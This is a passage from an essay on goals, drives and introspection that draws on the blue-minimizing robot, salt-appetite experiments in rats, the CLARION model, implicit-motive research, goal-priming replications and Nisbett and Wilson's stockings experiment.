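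That answer works better for people than for the robot. Nobody can predict a person's day neuron by neuron, so assuming that people have goals is very useful. The robot's program is only a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can predict the robot's behaviour in every case, while assuming that "it wants to minimize blue" gives wrong predictions in some. One could make the intentional description fit those cases by adding false beliefs, such as that the hologram is solid or that yellow objects are blue. But it is hard to know which beliefs to add without reading the program or watching the robot fail.

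According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett considers his chapter "True Believers" the flagship expression of his position. McCarthy responded in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), arguing that concepts like belief are meaningful only in approximate theories. On this view, "the robot wants to minimize blue" is a reasonable approximation in ordinary rooms but doesn't cover the hologram.

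Under the intentional stance, we can therefore still describe behaviour in terms of goals, and such a description can be more or less accurate. But it doesn't show where a goal is held. Alexander's robot and Dai's would get the same description, although only Dai's has a stored goal.

### Are people like this?

Alexander's post about the robot opens *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*, a series mostly about people that he wrote under the pen name Yvain. In a later post he observes that he can predict the computer player in the strategy game Civilization IV by assuming that it wants to win, although he couldn't follow its code. People predict each other the same way. Alexander suspects that they also apply this method to themselves, and are as confused as the robot's side module when their behaviour doesn't fit the goal they assumed.

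Alexander distinguishes an urge from a preference by asking whether it persists when circumstances change. On a diet, he may feel an urge to eat the cookie in front of him, but he says he would have no urge to press a button that teleported a cookie into his stomach, and wouldn't hesitate to press one that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed the ambition. Alexander therefore counts the ambition as something like a genuine preference and the urge as only a tendency.

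The teleported cookie is weak evidence for this, because someone who wants to taste a cookie has no reason to want one delivered to his stomach. The urge may have a goal that Alexander has misdescribed.

Elsewhere in the series, Alexander goes further and doubts that people have "true preferences" at all. People run from burning buildings, but most don't arrange to have their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single attitude to death that explains both. In his view, people only have different tendencies in different situations, and the nearest thing to a real preference is a tendency that holds up under reflection.

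Kowalski thinks people can act on rules and also understand what the rules are for. A passenger on the London Underground may press the alarm button on seeing smoke as automatically as the louse turns right, and might not realise there was a problem if the button didn't work. But a passenger who remembers that the button is for getting help can look for another way to get it.

"Rule-based system" covers two kinds of program. MYCIN stores its top goal and can print it. The blue-minimizing robot, the louse and the equation solver have only their rules, and their goals are only descriptions by a designer or observer, so they have no stored goal to report or to change through reflection. A thermostat is somewhere in between, because it has a target temperature but doesn't represent why anyone wants the room warm.

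Human drives are more like the louse's rules than like Rule 092. Natural selection gave people a mechanism that makes food attractive when they are hungry, without a stored statement that eating keeps them alive. But the louse's rules fix every movement in advance, whereas a hungry person can work out how to get food. A person can also learn what eating is for, and make herself eat when she is ill and has no appetite.

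## Salt hunger: an innate drive at work

In 1940 two doctors at Johns Hopkins, Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter, described a boy of three and a half who had craved salt for most of his life. According to his parents, he began licking the salt off crackers at about a year old. "Salt" was one of his first words, nearly everything he liked was salty, and he ate salt straight from the shaker. He came into hospital because of early sexual development, and the staff gave him the ordinary ward diet, which had far less salt than he was used to. He died about a week later. The post-mortem showed that his adrenal glands lacked most of the tissue that makes the hormones needed to retain sodium. He had been losing sodium all along, and the salt he ate had kept him alive.

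The boy was conscious of wanting salt and could ask for it, but neither he nor his parents knew what caused the want or what it was for. Explaining adrenal glands to him would presumably not have made him want salt any less, but treating the deficiency might have.

One case reconstructed from parents' memories can't show that the craving was innate. The boy had more than two years to learn, and he may have come to like salt because he felt better whenever he ate it. To rule this out, experimenters need an animal that has never eaten salt while short of it.

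### The lever that turned attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, came close to this with 12 rats. From time to time, a metal lever emerged from the wall of the rat's chamber with a sound. A tube then ran a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth, whether or not it had pressed the lever. A second lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution in the same way, and a third was followed by neither solution. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

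After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats overnight with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the body's signals of severe sodium loss. The rats had almost certainly never been in this state before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains that laboratory animals, like most modern humans, eat so much sodium that they almost never run short.

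The next day the levers came out again, at first with no solution to follow. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and afterwards all of them stayed within 8 cm of it. They had not yet tasted strong salt while depleted, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now taste good.

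The sugar lever attracted the rats no more than before and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. When the experimenters later gave them the salt solution again, the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any previous day. That night they drank 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. After several days with free access to salt, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the test.

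Earlier experiments had shown that salt-depleted rats would press a lever associated with salt, drink a flavour associated with it or return to a place where they had tasted it. But Robinson and Berridge point out that those rats might only have been looking for a way to relieve their distress. The new finding in 2013 was that the signal itself became attractive, even after the rats had learned to find it repulsive. This is hard to explain if a cue's value depends only on what followed it in the past, because this cue had only ever led to disgust.

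To reason its way to the lever, a rat would have had to know that salt relieves this unfamiliar feeling. Nothing in its life had taught it that, so the information had to be innate in some form. It could in principle have been an innate belief that the rat reasoned from. But gnawing a metal lever doesn't get salt out of a tube, and it looks much more like attraction to the lever than a step in a plan.

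To describe the change, Robinson and Berridge use a formula from the 2009 model. In simplified notation it is

V = r + log κ + γV′

V is the cue's current pull, r is the value the animal has learned for it, κ is the present state of body and brain, and γV′ is the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is −2 and nothing else is coming. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so V is −2 and the rat avoids the lever. If sodium loss raises κ to 150, its logarithm is about 5 and V rises to about 3, with r unchanged. The state's effect has to be added, because multiplying −2 by a positive number can't make it positive. The rats didn't become keener on the sugar lever, so κ must rise specifically for salt cues, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain picks those out.

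The study's brain evidence is weaker than its behavioural evidence. Robinson and Berridge divided 21 other rats among four conditions and counted cells containing Fos, a protein that marks recent activity. Combining the salt lever with salt depletion greatly increased Fos in several brain regions involved in reward. But the groups were small, and the increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, which the paper's summary includes among its findings, was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

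Salt may also be unusual in how much its appeal depends on the body's state. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) notes that bodily states affect many pleasures, so that food is more rewarding to a hungry person and warmth to a cold one. Those are mostly changes of degree, but in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), strong salt suppressed licking and dopamine neuron activity in normal rats and strongly increased both after sodium depletion. The paper describes salt as the only food known to switch from punishment to reward in this way.

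### Wanting and liking

The title of the 2013 paper puts "wanting" in quotation marks because the word has a technical meaning. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson use "wanting" for the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it, and "liking" for the pleasure of having the reward. Neither is a considered judgement that the reward is worth having. Berridge and Robinson argue that large and robust brain systems that include dopamine produce "wanting", while "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile systems and does not need dopamine.

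Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, suggested that dopamine makes rewards wanted. They reviewed the literature and reported a new study of which responses to reward animals kept after losing dopamine. They concluded that dopamine is responsible neither for the pleasure of rewards, which many scientists then thought it carried, nor for learning what predicts them.

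Both "wanting" and "liking" changed in the salt experiment, so it doesn't separate the two. As the lever's appearance was ending, over 80% of the salt-depleted rats stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when they taste something good. "Liking" in a rat refers to these movements, and whether the rat also feels pleasure is a separate question. The experiment does show that an animal can want something it has never liked before.

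If people can want things without liking them, it is not obvious that they do everything for pleasure. Hume's man, who said that he wanted money for pleasure, might be right about only some of his wants. A person who assumes that he enjoys a thing because he reaches for it could be wrong.

### From a drive to a plan

A drive that makes salt attractive doesn't explain how an animal or a person gets some. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), by Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain with future AI in mind, proposes how the two fit together. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns during the animal's life and a part whose circuits come mostly ready-made from the genome. He calls the second part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the first part can learn almost anything,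 and the second determines what it has to learn. Byrnes's account of the rats has four steps.

1. The cortex, which contains a learned model of the world, produces a thought. In the salt experiment it might be that salt is about to arrive.
2. Other learned circuits, the "Thought Assessors", turn this thought into predictions. One is a general estimate of how good the situation or plan is, which Byrnes calls a valence prediction. Hundreds of narrower ones are about the body, such as a prediction that there will soon be salt on the tongue.
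3. The Steering Subsystem receives these predictions along with signals about the state of the body. It contains an innate circuit that works roughly like the rule "if short of salt and about to taste salt, issue positive valence".
4. If the thought includes an action and its valence is positive, the animal carries out the action. Otherwise it doesn't.

On this account the rats made the same prediction of salt before and after the injections. Only the innate circuit's response to it changed.

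The same machinery can produce plans for more distant goals. When Byrnes thinks of walking to a shelf to get candy, the walking has no appeal, but the candy does, so the thought as a whole has positive valence and he gets up. Only the world-model represents the shelf, but without the innate circuits nothing would favour a walk towards it over a walk anywhere else. After enough trips, the walk can acquire positive valence of its own, and he may find himself at the shelf without having thought of candy. Derived goals in NARS can similarly persist after they stop serving their original purpose. Experiments have shown something similar in rats, which after very long training keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

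However, a rat's drives often fail to affect its plans. Byrnes compares the salt study with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Without that experience, they seemed not to realise that they should prefer the drink when thirsty.

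Byrnes's explanation is that predictions about the body fade quickly with delay and distraction, while valence predictions extend much further into the future. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, but a rat that wanted sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. As support, he cites another of Balleine's results, in which rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when full but often didn't open the flap.

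Dickinson's own experience provides a human example. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, later drank too much wine, and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see it on the stalls, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged. Although he had acquired the aversion overnight, he would still have said at breakfast that he wanted watermelon.

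A 1983 experiment suggests that salt hunger can also increase activity without directing it. Dickinson and a colleague trained rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door while the other door opened by itself, and for the rest it was the reverse. The experimenters then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and induced salt hunger. How much the rats pressed the lever depended on how much salt water they had received in training, but not on whether pressing it had given them access to the salt water. Byrnes thinks that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, that this expectation made them more likely to do whatever they thought of doing, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

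The experimental results are much firmer than this account of them. Byrnes doesn't try to prove his framework, and he describes his explanation of the salt rats' behaviour as his main guess. He also suggests a rival explanation, that the rats had at some time been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, and had generalised from that. They would have had to generalise a long way, from rat feed to a solution three times as salty as seawater, but accidental learning of this kind probably does happen. When experimenters repeated the thirst experiment with very dilute sugar water, the rats chose correctly without special experience, perhaps because it tasted like the ordinary water they had always drunk when thirsty. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified the point about delay, since just thinking of a food can make people feel sick.

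### Many rewards and no goal of reproduction

Natural selection favoured salt hunger because animals that ate salt when they needed it left more descendants. But Byrnes's account doesn't require a rat or a child to have a goal of leaving descendants. Eliezer Yudkowsky generalises this point in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Evolution selects genes only by how many copies of them reach later generations, yet no human had an explicit concept of "inclusive genetic fitness" before the twentieth century. People enjoy sex with contraception, and learning about evolution doesn't make them enjoy it less.

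Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could in principle have reproduction as its only terminal goal. It wouldn't need hunger, since it would eat once it understood that starving animals have no offspring. He gives two main reasons why no such creature evolved, the first being that it would need a great deal of knowledge. An animal can't work out that fat eaten in autumn will get it through the winter to mate in spring. But it can learn where to find food that tastes good now, so selection favoured rewards for immediate outcomes that tended to lead to offspring later.

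His second reason is that evolution can't rewrite a design from scratch. Brains had been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. Making planning serve the existing rewards was much simpler than replacing them with one explicit goal. The result was many separate desires, which Yudkowsky describes as "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire."

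The phrase is misleading in one respect, because natural selection never had a utility function to splinter. Kowalski's designer had goals for her louse, whereas under selection the animals whose rewards happened to work simply survived. Selection gave the boy his salt hunger, but it had no purpose that the hunger could have failed to carry out, or that he ought to have been serving instead.

### How drives select goals in CLARION

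A programmer can build drives into a machine. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models salt appetite with a learning program that includes a function measuring how far the body is from its normal state. CLARION, a general computer model of the mind by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, has drives and a layer above them that represents its goals explicitly.

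Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, describe the two layers. Drives are implicit, and several can be active at once. Some are physiological, such as those for food, water and sleep. Others are social, such as the drives for power and achievement, which resemble the implicit motives that psychologists measure with picture stories. An explicit goal is more specific, and the program pursues only one at a time. The general formula for the strength of a drive is

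strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit is how much the agent lacks something, and the stimulus is how strongly the situation offers it. The gain and the baseline are settings that can differ between individuals. For food, Wilson and colleagues use a variant:

strength = 0.95 × the larger of (0.30 × deficit) and (stimulus × deficit)

Suppose an office worker has a food deficit of 0.8 and smells lunch, a stimulus of 0.9. The larger term is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the strength of the drive is 0.95 × 0.72, or about 0.68. With no food around, the stimulus is 0 and the first term is larger, so the strength is 0.95 × 0.24, or about 0.23. Without the first term, a starving agent would have no drive to look for food until it came across some.

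The program then has to choose a goal. In Gomez and Sun (2024), *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, the strength of a goal is the sum over all drives of each drive's strength multiplied by its relevance to the goal. If the worker's drive for company has a strength of 0.35, lunch with a friend might have a relevance of 0.8 to food and 0.7 to company, which gives it a strength of about 0.79. A sandwich alone at the desk, with a relevance of 0.9 to food and none to company, gets about 0.62. The program chooses at random but favours stronger goals, so it will usually choose lunch with the friend. (The relevances are invented, as are the worker's deficit and stimulus.)

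If CLARION had MYCIN's WHY command, a user could ask why the worker was walking to the canteen and learn that the goal was lunch with a friend. A second WHY would return a set of drive strengths, with no further goal behind them. People may be in a similar position when they can state a goal but not what made it attractive. CLARION isn't evidence of this, because Wilson and colleagues assume that people can't readily observe the processes that generate drives. The model's numbers aren't measurements either, since Gomez and Sun set out to reproduce differences between groups of experimental subjects without fitting the model closely to the data.

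The salt rats also show a limit of the basic formula. With a deficit of 0 and no baseline, the drive for salt is 0, which would make a rat indifferent to the lever. The rats actually fled from it, so a model of them would need a second drive to avoid nasty tastes, and sodium loss would have to weaken that drive.

### Sloman's objection

In all of these models, an animal or program wants something because it will bring a reward or satisfy a need. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman objects to treating this as the general rule. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he argues that an animal could have a mechanism that creates a motive when certain circumstances trigger it, much as a reflex produces a movement. The animal would then pursue the goal without expecting any reward. Evolution might preserve such a mechanism because the motives it created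 had been useful to the animal's ancestors, for instance by leading them to explore and pick up information that helped them much later. The animal would not need to know about this benefit.

A defender of rewards who says exploring must feel good, or the animal would not do it, needs evidence of the good feeling besides the exploring itself. Otherwise the argument is circular. And even if a brain needs some internal signal in favour of an action before it acts, as Byrnes thinks, the animal need not be acting to get that signal. In Byrnes's scheme, an innate circuit can make the idea of mating attractive to a rat the first time the rat thinks of it, without any past reward.

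The rats' first approach to the lever fits Sloman's view fairly well, since they had never learned from experience that strong salt could be rewarding. But they also showed signs of "liking" the lever before any salt arrived, so they may have been anticipating pleasure. A better test would be to find an animal that keeps pursuing something while showing no sign of pleasure, either beforehand or when it succeeds. Even then, a defender of the reward view could suggest that there was a reward the experimenters had not thought to measure.

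## Picture stories and questionnaires: motives people do not report

Unlike rats, people can say what they want, but psychologists who study implicit motives avoid asking them because they doubt that people know. Implicit motives are lasting dispositions to find certain experiences rewarding. In an example from *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives*, one person in a group discussion enjoys influencing the others, while another enjoys making new friends.

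Most of the research covers three motives. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, define the need for achievement as a capacity for getting pleasure from mastering challenging tasks, the need for affiliation as a capacity for getting it from close, friendly relationships, and the need for power as a capacity for getting it from having an impact on other people.

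### Scoring a story

The usual method is the Picture Story Exercise, in which participants write stories about pictures rather than answer questions about themselves. *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* describes a version with six pictures, each shown for ten seconds. One shows two women in a laboratory, and another shows a ship's captain with a passenger. After each picture, participants have a few minutes to write about who the people are, what they think, feel and wish for, what led to the scene and what happens next.

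Trained coders then go through the stories with a manual. They score achievement when a character is concerned with doing something well. According to *Implicit Motives and Men's Perceived Constraint in Fatherhood*, they score affiliation for a concern with starting, keeping or repairing friendly relations, and power for a concern with influencing others. Here is how a coder might score a short invented story about the women in the laboratory:

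- "Anna wants this measurement to be more exact than anyone's before." Achievement, because she is aiming at a standard of excellence.
- "Her supervisor stands over her to make sure she does it the approved way." Power, because the supervisor is controlling what Anna does.
- "Anna pours the liquid into the flask." No score.
- "Afterwards they go for coffee, as they have every Friday since they became friends." Affiliation.

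The coder adds up the scores from all six stories and usually corrects for length, since a longer story tends to contain more scorable sentences. Coders can apply the rules consistently. Two coders in *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace* reached an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The rules for scoring the stories came from experiments. Researchers aroused a motive in one group and looked for themes that appeared more often in its stories than in a control group's. To put people under pressure to achieve, Atkinson (1953) had the experimenter tell them that the tasks would show the full extent of their ability, time them openly and hurry them along. The method assumes that someone who writes this kind of story without pressure has a strong motive all the time.

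A questionnaire is much more direct. Respondents rate how well general statements, such as "I enjoy difficult work," describe them. Psychologists call the motives measured this way explicit or self-attributed.

### Two motives with one name

The psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues developed the scoring for achievement and wanted to show that it measured something like an animal's drive. Hunger helps a rat learn a maze, and they expected the need for achievement to help people learn similarly. A self-reported desire for achievement didn't have the same effect on learning, so they concluded that such desires do not function as motives.

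McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger later took a milder view in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (1989), arguing that people have two systems of motivation. Implicit motives grow out of emotional experience, much of it before a child can speak. Doing the activity arouses them, and they affect what a person does spontaneously over long periods. Self-attributed motives develop later, as people form a picture of themselves and of what is worth wanting. Social demands and expectations arouse these motives, which affect what people choose or say in a particular situation.

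Suppose a woman thinks of herself as ambitious but gets little pleasure from mastering hard things. On this theory, she might sign up for an advanced course when her manager asks who wants to get ahead, and then study very little on her own.

William Spangler tested part of the theory in 1992 with two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering 105 articles on achievement. Story scores best predicted outcomes such as career success when the task itself was challenging, while questionnaire scores did so when there were external or social incentives. This is roughly the pattern McClelland and his colleagues expected. The correlations were modest, though larger on average for the stories. The results also count against the view that the stories measure nothing.

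Oliver Schultheiss, a psychologist in the same tradition, explains the pattern by distinguishing declarative from non-declarative content. In his account, implicit motives respond mainly to non-verbal signals, such as another person's facial expression, and affect non-declarative measures such as hormone levels, effort and skill learning. Explicit motives respond to words and affect declarative measures such as judgements and stated goals. In a 2005 experiment, he and his colleagues arranged for people to win or lose a contest that involved a sequence of movements. People with high power scores learned the sequence better if they had won and worse if they had lost, although they had not set out to learn it.

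The writer of a picture story states nothing about herself, so the story is not a declarative measure, even though it is made of words. Only the coder connects Anna's wish for an exact measurement with the writer's own motives. In *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, Schultheiss (2021) rejects a test that uses similar pictures but has people mark statements about the characters as true or false. He argues that this test measures something close to explicit motives.

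Later studies partly fit Schultheiss's account. *The added value of implicit motives for management research* describes work by Brunstein and Schmitt in which the implicit achievement motive predicted how hard people tried to improve at a task, but the explicit one did not. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* reanalysed data from 309 people in the United States and Germany who had listed their personal goals. These goals were related to their questionnaire scores but generally not to their implicit motives.

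But the division is not strict. As its title suggests, *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* linked story scores to people's decisions, which one might have expected the explicit system to govern. Defenders of the theory could reply that people make many decisions without deliberating. That may well be true, but they would then need a way to tell in advance which decisions belong to which system.

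### How little the two scores agree

Köllner and Schultheiss collected every study they could find up to 2009 that measured the same motive with both stories and self-reports. They had 167 correlations from 56 samples, with 6,151 people in all. After correcting for sampling and measurement error, they obtained these averages:

| Motive | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
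| All three | 0.130 | 0.077 to 0.183 |
| Achievement | 0.139 | 0.080 to 0.198 |
| Affiliation | 0.116 | 0.050 to 0.182 |
| Power | 0.038 | −0.055 to 0.131 |

A correlation of 0.130 means that the two scores share 1.7% of their variance, so researchers can predict almost nothing about the content of people's stories from how those people describe their own motives. Spangler had found a similarly low average for achievement, 0.088 across 36 correlations. The two scores agree no better in older people, so living with a motive for decades doesn't seem to help people report it.

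The correlation is lowest for power, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the data don't show that power really differs from the other two motives. If the difference is real, it might be because people know they like power and don't want to admit it. Köllner and Schultheiss had predicted a low correlation for this reason.

Older studies found higher correlations, which was the strongest pattern in the data. By about 2000 the expected correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires and published the results that supported doing so. They doubt another explanation, that people have lost touch with their motives since the 1950s. If early results were published selectively, even 0.130 is too high. The bias could have reversed once the theory of two systems was established,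 because a researcher who found a high correlation might then have suspected a mistake. But Köllner and Schultheiss think journals would still have published high correlations as interesting exceptions.

### Two motives or one bad test?

Critics have long suspected that the two scores disagree because the story test is poor. *The James Personality Inventory*, a dissertation on a multiple-choice test of the need for achievement, argues that the stories are too unreliable to serve as a standard for other tests. Random error in a test weakens its correlation with everything else, according to the formula

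observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for measurement error, using estimated average reliabilities of 0.86 for the stories and 0.75 for the questionnaires. This raised the overall correlation from 0.095 to 0.130. But the 0.86 is based on how well coders agree about the same stories. It doesn't measure whether the same person would write similar stories a month later.

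If the reliability of the stories is only 0.30, the true correlation would be 0.095 / √(0.30 × 0.75), or about 0.20, which is still only 4% of shared variance. For the true correlation to reach 0.7, the reliability of the stories would have to be about 0.02, and a test that noisy could not correlate above about 0.16 with anything. Unreliability may hide some of the agreement between the two measures, but it can't plausibly hide most of it.

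The two formats may also be too different to compare. People write the stories in response to particular scenes, but answer the questionnaires about their behaviour in general. A few researchers have therefore written questionnaires that match the scoring manual closely, and some have attached them to the same pictures. According to Köllner and Schultheiss, one such study found better agreement and later ones did not.

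Köllner and Schultheiss, however, compare their result with a meta-analysis of impulsivity, in which questionnaires and laboratory tasks correlated at only 0.097. They take this as an example of independence, but it also suggests that questionnaires and performance tests may disagree whatever psychologists use them to measure. In that case, the disagreement is not special evidence about motives. Schultheiss's criticism of the true-or-false picture test doesn't settle the matter, because his theory and the view that scores mostly reflect the format both predict that replacing stories with true-or-false answers would turn an implicit measure into an explicit one.

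The better evidence for two motives is Spangler's finding that the two scores predict different things. If one test were just a bad measure of the same motive, it would predict the same outcomes as the good test, only less well. It wouldn't do better than the good test when the task is challenging and worse when there are social incentives. Thrash and Elliot (2002) note that both kinds of motive energize and direct behaviour, which they think justifies calling them both motives.

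Even if there are two motives, people may still be aware of the implicit one. The correlations compare people with one another. A man may know that he loves winning but not whether he loves it more than most people do, and his questionnaire score depends partly on what he takes to be normal. People could even rank their own three motives correctly while the correlation across a large group stayed close to zero. The low correlations show that researchers can't replace the stories with questionnaires, but they are weaker evidence that people can't tell by introspection what they find rewarding.

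### Words that were supposed to trigger a goal

An implicit motive is a lasting disposition. Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that a passing cue can trigger a goal, which people can then pursue without being aware of it. They call this goal priming.

The best-known experiments are by the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) describes them in detail. In 2001 Bargh's team gave 78 people a word-search puzzle. Some people's puzzles included words about achievement, such as "compete" and "succeed", while the others' had neutral words, such as "carpet" and "river". Everyone then did more word searches, and those who had seen the achievement words found more words. Harris and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

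In another of the 2001 experiments, a five-minute break between the puzzles more than doubled the effect. Bargh's team thought this showed that the words had activated a goal and not just an idea, because a goal gets stronger until the person attains it.

Custers and Aarts (2010), in *The Unconscious Will*, reviewed the evidence and proposed that when a cue brings an outcome to mind, consciously or not, the brain prepares actions that have produced it before and registers whether it has pleasant associations. If it does, they argued, the person puts effort into achieving it. In one experiment, researchers flashed words too briefly for people to see, then asked them to squeeze a handgrip. Words about exertion made people start squeezing sooner, but only those also shown positive words such as "nice" squeezed harder and for longer. The hidden words did not affect how motivated people said they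 were.

Custers and Aarts accept that visible words, like those in the 2001 puzzles, might have led people to form a conscious intention, so they put more weight on studies with hidden cues. In one, people squeezed a handgrip to earn money. They squeezed harder for a pound than for a penny, even when they could not consciously see which coin was on the screen.

These experiments support a more modest claim than "unconscious will" suggests. The people with the handgrip knew they were squeezing for money and were unaware only of how much. Bargh's participants presumably knew they were trying to find words, but an earlier puzzle may have made them try harder without their noticing. The first section distinguished being unaware of a want from being unaware that it affected a particular choice, and these studies mostly concern the second.

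A study by Custers and Aarts comes closest to supporting the stronger claim, although the experimenters openly offered an incentive. They told everyone that there might be time after a test of skill with a computer mouse for a lottery with tickets to a student party. Before the test, they flashed words about socializing to some of them. These people worked faster, especially if they had positive associations with socializing, but did not report wanting to socialize more.

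### The replication record

Harris and colleagues tried to repeat two of the 2001 experiments. The original materials no longer existed, so they rebuilt the puzzles from the published description. Participants drew a sealed puzzle from a box, so that the experimenter could not know which kind they had.

In the first attempt, with 98 people, those who saw the achievement words did slightly worse, finding an average of 17.8 words compared with 19.4 for the others. In the second, with 66 people and the five-minute break, the averages were 19.28 and 19.29. The first attempt had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, and the second had 80%. Neither could have reliably detected a small effect. Bargh suggested that the experimenter's absence from the room might have mattered, but Harris and colleagues point out that other researchers had reported priming effects over the internet,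 with no experimenter present.

Harris and colleagues also noticed a possible flaw in the original design. Bargh's team apparently used only one puzzle for each condition. If the achievement puzzle gave better practice for the later ones, for instance because more of its words ran diagonally, people who started with it would have done better whatever the words meant. Harris and colleagues used five arrangements for each condition.

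Meta-analyses have been more favorable to priming. In *From Primed Concepts to Action* (2016), Weingarten, Chen and colleagues combined 352 effects from 133 studies that used words as cues. *On Priming Action*, their summary, gives an average effect of 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model, and describes publication bias as minimal. Even if that average is right, the original 2001 experiment was much too small. A study needs about 290 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33, nearly four times as many as that experiment had.

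However, an average of published studies can be misleading if the studies are unreliable. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, examined 13 experiments in real settings, most of them in call centres. In a typical experiment, some employees worked with a photograph of a woman winning a race in front of them. The average effect was 0.64, almost twice the 0.34 that another meta-analysis had found for openly giving people a goal. It would be very surprising if a photograph that people hardly noticed affected them more than being told what to aim for.

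The smallest studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that small studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished. Shanks and Vadillo tried several statistical corrections for this. Of the two they considered trustworthy here, one reduced the effect to 0.30, with an interval that included zero, and the other gave an implausible negative figure. Supporters of goal priming responded with *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, which added three laboratory experiments and again found an average effect of 0.44, but adding studies doesn't remove the bias if the ones that failed are still missing.

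Repeating the original experiments is a better test, because researchers who announce a replication in advance can't easily leave out a disappointing result. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* collected 70 close replications of social priming, a wider category that includes effects on attitudes as well as goals. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an original author succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was almost exactly zero. It seems more likely that something in how the original authors ran or analysed the studies favoured a positive result than that they have skills others lack.

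The dispute has continued. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and concluded that priming is real and survives corrections for bias. In August 2026 the blog Replication Index published *Priming*, a list of objections to that analysis. Its author says *Psychological Bulletin* declined to consider the list as a correction, and challenges believers to show that priming works in the laboratory. An earlier post there, from January, observes that priming studies have largely disappeared from social psychology journals, although nobody has retracted the old ones.

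Given this evidence, it would be a mistake to rely on the claim that a stray word can make a person pursue a goal. The case for implicit motives doesn't depend on that claim, because the picture stories measure dispositions people already have. Someone can misjudge how much she enjoys winning even if no hidden word has ever made her want to win.

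## Asking people why they chose: how far introspection reaches

Questionnaires and picture stories give conflicting results about people's lasting motives, but neither covers particular decisions. People might be more accurate when asked why they made a choice a few seconds ago. If they are often wrong even then, we have little reason to trust their answers to a whole series of such questions, like the ones Hume put to the man who exercised.

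### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment that looked like a consumer survey. The researchers showed 52 passers-by in a shop four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most.

The interviewer then asked people why they had chosen that pair, and nobody mentioned its position on the table. When the interviewer asked directly whether the position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or the interviewer was mad.

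Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. They aren't sure what causes it, but they guess that shoppers like to look at everything before choosing, which favours whatever they see last.

Nisbett and Wilson are more confident about where people's reasons come from. They think someone who explains why he likes a pair of stockings doesn't remember how he reached that opinion, but considers what would plausibly make a person like stockings, such as the knit, sheerness or weave, and not their position on a table. Similarly, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. MYCIN answers WHY from a record of what it did, whereas they think people answer from a theory, usually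 one shared by everyone around them.

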